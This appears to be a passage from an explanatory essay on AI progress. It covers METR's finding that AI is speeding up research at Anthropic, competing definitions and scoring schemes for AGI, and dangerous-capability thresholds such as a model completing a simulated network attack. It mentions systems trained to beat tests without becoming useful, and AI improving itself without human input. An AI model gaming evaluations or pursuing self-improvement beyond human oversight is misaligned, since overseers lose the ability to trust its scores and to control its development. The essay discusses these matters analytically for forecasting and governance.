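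METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the present acceleration. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of it, but that other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. AI speeding up AI research would be the first stage of the feedback that Good described, and METR's assessment is more direct evidence of that feedback than the share of code that AI writes.

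The size of the effect is much less certain than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of it.

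Epoch's index shows no matching second change in pace, since the best public score rose by about 15 points a year both before and after November 2025. This may be because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or because the public index can't include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the internal models behind METR's finding finished training between July and October 2026.

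Growth in a total can also speed up even when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the revenue of leading AI companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic had become a bigger share of the total. Similarly, an index of the best models can start to rise faster when a company or method that was already improving more quickly takes the lead.

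It is unclear whether Anthropic's scores jumped once or began rising faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. The distinction matters because a larger model could produce a single jump without any feedback, while AI that keeps speeding up research should make the line steeper. Results from a few more models should help distinguish the two.

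### Whether a smooth past counts against a future break

Broad measures of AI have so far risen without a large jump, except possibly at Mythos. This is evidence against the idea that general ability leaps unpredictably whenever developers build a bigger model. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that a break will come once AI can do AI research by itself. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists their researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, so people who expect such a break would, like their opponents, have predicted a fairly smooth record up to now.

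AI Impacts' examples support this caution. A trend is a good guide as long as the process behind it stays the same. But the telegraph carried messages by an entirely different means than ships, so no one could have predicted it from centuries of records of Atlantic crossings. Several of the largest jumps in the study have the same explanation.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 put the speed of crossing the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend, but aeroplanes had been improving steadily. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years ahead of trend, in 1956. A forecaster could have seen the crossing coming by studying aeroplanes, but not by studying ocean liners. This suggests looking for warning signs in AI by tracking how much research AI systems do without help and how much each improvement speeds up the next, as well as their test scores.

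If METR is right, partial automation has already sped up progress at Anthropic without an obvious break in the trend. This is some evidence that progress will accelerate gradually as AI automates more of AI research. The evidence is limited because, by Amdahl's law, the last steps done by humans can hold back most of the gain until they are automated.

METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Whether progress is smooth or sudden, outsiders will probably see it late, because companies may use the models that show a change of pace for months before anyone else can test them.

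## Could anyone tell that AGI had arrived?

Anyone who plans to act when AGI arrives needs a way to tell that it has. A government might want to tighten its rules at that point, or a company might promise to stop training larger models. People would have to agree on what counts as AGI, and they are far from doing so. One definition listed in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people. According to jasmi.news, Sam Altman has used a much weaker one, under which AGI handles complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system could meet Altman's standard many years before it met the other.

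In 2025, people who had used OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether it was AGI. This counts against the expectation, held by some people in the industry, that they will know AGI when they see it.

### Effects, inner workings and test results

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests. They argue that each kind has a fatal flaw.

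OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter enormously. But whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs also depends on employers, laws and supporting inventions, so laboratory tests of the AI alone can't establish it. Suppose a system does accounts better than any accountant, but the law requires a human signature. Under this definition, a change in the law could make the system AGI even if the system itself stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI of this kind only in retrospect.

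*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions and proposes avoiding this problem by asking what a system could do if people let it. The accounting system would then qualify before the law changed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can imitate the messiness of real work well enough to measure this potential. Their doubt is reasonable for running a hospital but weaker for programming, where a tester can give an AI a real project and inspect the result. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Testers could estimate that share one occupation at a time, but it would probably rise over many years and wouldn't identify a date when AGI arrived.

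Definitions based on inner workings go back to the first use of the term. In a 1997 article on military technology, Mark Gubrud required AGI to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. Others require understanding or consciousness. Researchers have no agreed way to detect either in a machine, so they judge its behaviour instead, most famously with the Turing test. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models already passed some versions of the test, which in practice often shows how easy people are to fool. Passing it was also the weaker version of Kurzweil's milestone for 2029, so on a lenient reading that milestone came years early, but without the general agreement he expected.

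The most common definitions of AGI are based on test results. One Metaculus question defines human-machine intelligence parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers can train systems to beat a test without making them useful. The models that led Epoch AI's index but fell short at its office work support their objection.

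Tests are still the best of the three, because people can run them before a system is released and can learn something when it fails. Morris and colleagues write that a tester can show a system is not AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Proving that a system is AGI is much harder, since no list of tasks is complete.

### Five levels and two scales

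Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with levels similar to those used for driving automation. Their scheme, Levels of AGI, rates a system by performance (how well it does compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it does that well). The table shows where they placed some systems in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow AI | General AI |
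|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

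From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the competent level but were still at the emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them as emerging AGI overall.

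The levels make it easier to say what people disagree about. Morris and colleagues think "competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions, while OpenAI's charter describes something closer to "exceptional AGI". A company that announced AGI would have to say which level it meant. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, because people may decide to use even a very capable system only as a tool.

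"Levels of AGI" does not propose a set of tests or decide how many tasks a system must pass. It predicts that the pass mark will be very high but below 100 percent. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 85 out of 100 tasks would be competent AGI if the pass mark were 80, but emerging AGI if it were 90. The levels therefore replace the dispute about a single threshold with several smaller disputes.

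In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five grades of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general. A system that could do all legal and medical work but nothing else would fit neither description well. Finer grades would help describe it, but someone would still have to decide which grade counts as AGI.

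To place a system at the 90th percentile, a tester also has to know how skilled people perform on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, reports that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance and do not cover the full range of human cognition.

Even this scheme does not treat all levels alike. Morris and colleagues suggest that competent AGI may bring rapid social change, and that the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress to the next level. Someone who believes in a threshold could accept the scheme and place that threshold at one of its levels.

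### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that Morris and colleagues left unspecified. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human ability tests. The paper divides intelligence into ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

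| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speaking | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

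GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A straight line through the two scores reaches 95 in September 2028, close to his 50 percent date.

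The straight line hides the fact that there has been no progress on storing memories. GPT-5 does not learn from its conversations the way a new employee learns from the first week at work. Khoja and Hiscott expect most of the other gaps to close through ordinary engineering, but think memory needs a breakthrough about as large as the invention of reasoning models. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast. In August 2026, though, the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the newer models had no official scores to confirm his view.

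Critics have focused on how the ten scores are combined into one. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 percent on speed and nothing on storing memories. It earns nine points for speed, but he doubts that people should call something generally intelligent if it retains nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to taking a simple average, which lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Multiplying the ten scores together is the opposite extreme, since a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, despite the obvious progress between them.

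Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They warn that a system with 90 points could still have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. But the score for a single ability can also conceal a serious weakness. Avoiding made-up facts is worth only four points, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any. A system that was perfect at everything else but invented facts as often as those models would score 96, enough to pass Khoja's mark of 95, though many employers would hesitate to let it work without supervision.

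Observers would also have to decide whether workarounds count. Suppose an AI assistant saves notes about each customer and rereads them before every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say the notes hide the assistant's lack of memory, since they say the same about models that reread very long texts or search the web for facts they can't recall. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, however it does it, and would probably give the assistant credit if the notes worked well enough. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the same assistant was AGI.

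*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-part definition with one protection against moving the goalposts. Psychologists had already settled on the abilities, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a system turns out to lack. But the paper also finds the definition unclear about whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step. This matters for a threshold because a machine that answers questions well has very different effects from one that pursues a project by itself.

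### When people had to decide

In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. According to Morris and colleagues, they considered generality the essential property, and noted that the leading language models could discuss many topics, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality is not enough, because a model that can write code or do mathematics may still be wrong too often. They classed these models as "emerging AGI".

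The two sides largely agreed on what the models could do, but not on whether to call it AGI. No sudden transformation followed, but this hardly tests the threshold view, because its supporters can say they meant a more capable system. They can say this about any system that fails to transform the world, unless they specify beforehand what would count as AGI.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the original terms gave it rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. jasmi.news cites a report in The Information that the contract defined AGI as systems that could bring in $100 billion in profits, about $3 billion more than Apple made in 2024.

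Defining AGI by the profits a system *could* earn requires a forecast, and two companies with opposite interests might make very different ones. Accountants can measure only the profits it has already earned. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. A brilliant system might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply.

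The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. In October 2025 the companies announced a revised agreement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Less would also depend on the declaration, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. This was a sensible way to manage a contract that relied on an unclear term, but the panel would still need an agreed definition of AGI.

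Other companies have reasons to declare AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the heads of AI companies have promised it within a few years, and that part of their companies' value may depend on those promises. A declaration could also attract customers and talented staff. It would therefore be weak evidence of AGI unless outsiders could check it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some people called it AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation did not, even though Astra had solved most of its ARC-AGI-3 test and, with OpenAI's context-management features, nearly all of it. The foundation's caution makes sense given the purpose of its tests. François Chollet, who created the first ones, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers. Such puzzles can show that a system lacks something people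 have, but a system that solves them may still lack other things.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also denied that Astra was AGI. His own standards show how hard it is to define the threshold consistently. In 2022 he proposed five tasks for judging AGI, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2025 he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which excludes physical skills. A system that could do everything except cook would fail the first standard but might pass the second.

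### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI developers do use thresholds to make decisions, but mostly for particular dangerous abilities. For the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As a model's dangerous abilities increase, it moves to a higher level, which requires the company to contain it more securely and restrict its use more tightly.

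The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical threats, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "high" threshold in any area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "critical" threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI can apply these rules without deciding whether the model is AGI.

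In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend a similar approach for governments. They write that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI because AI systems acquire different abilities at different times. They want policy to depend on AI's capacity for advanced hacking, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They point out that an AI might threaten national security even if people refused to call it AGI because it could not fold clothes. Seven months later, Hendrycks and new co-authors published a definition of AGI. They still listed AI capable of causing a pandemic or conducting cyberwarfare separately, and said that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

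The scoring in *A Definition of AGI* shows why a general measure is a poor warning of these dangers. All of science is worth two points, the questions are at the level of a well-educated adult, and GPT-4 already had both points. A later model could learn enough virology to help someone make a weapon without its score changing. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that the order in which a system acquires skills affects its safety, since strong chemical engineering skills without good ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

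Two models from early 2026 show how separate thresholds work in practice. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would have taken an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos was about as capable, or slightly more so. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 with safeguards intended to block its most dangerous uses.

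A specific, measured ability led both companies to act, which no definition of AGI has done. Separate thresholds make it easier to establish what a model can do, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept, and the two companies responded very differently to similar results. Companies also write these thresholds themselves and can change them when a model comes close.

### Watching for automated AI research

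Someone who expects a break can accept all these objections to AGI and reply that the break doesn't depend on AGI, since Good's argument is about machines that design better machines. On this view, people should watch for automated AI research and don't need to settle how AGI is defined.

This is the best reply available to defenders of the threshold view. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of system "Recursive AI" and define it as AI that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development and produce markedly more advanced systems "without human input". They think it could lead to rapid gains and possibly superintelligence. Recursive AI is a much narrower target than AGI, and companies already keep records of the work involved.

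Like their opponents, Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, but they expect obstacles to limit it. The obstacles they list include the need for data that researchers can collect only by dealing with people and the physical world, the cost of computing, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas while neglecting those that lead to real breakthroughs.

Automated research is easier to define than AGI, but its arrival may not be obvious either. If a company keeps one employee to approve each large training run, its system never works without human input and so never meets the definition of Recursive AI. Yet if that employee approves every run within a minute, progress might be almost as fast as under full automation. In another company, AI might do 99 percent of the work while the remaining 1 percent took people months. A definition based only on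 who does the work would treat the two companies alike, although only the first might be undergoing an intelligence explosion.

For this reason, it also helps to measure the pace of research. OpenAI's 2025 framework included pace in its critical threshold for self-improvement. A model could reach the threshold by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping to produce an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Requiring a sustained pace would exclude a single lucky discovery.

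METR's central estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is a factor of 1.9, well below a fivefold speed-up. The comparison is rough, since METR studied a different company and started from a later date. METR's result also depended heavily on its method, so people using the same data might disagree for months about whether a company had passed such a threshold. But their dispute would be about a quantity that more data could settle, which is rarely true of arguments about whether a system is AGI.
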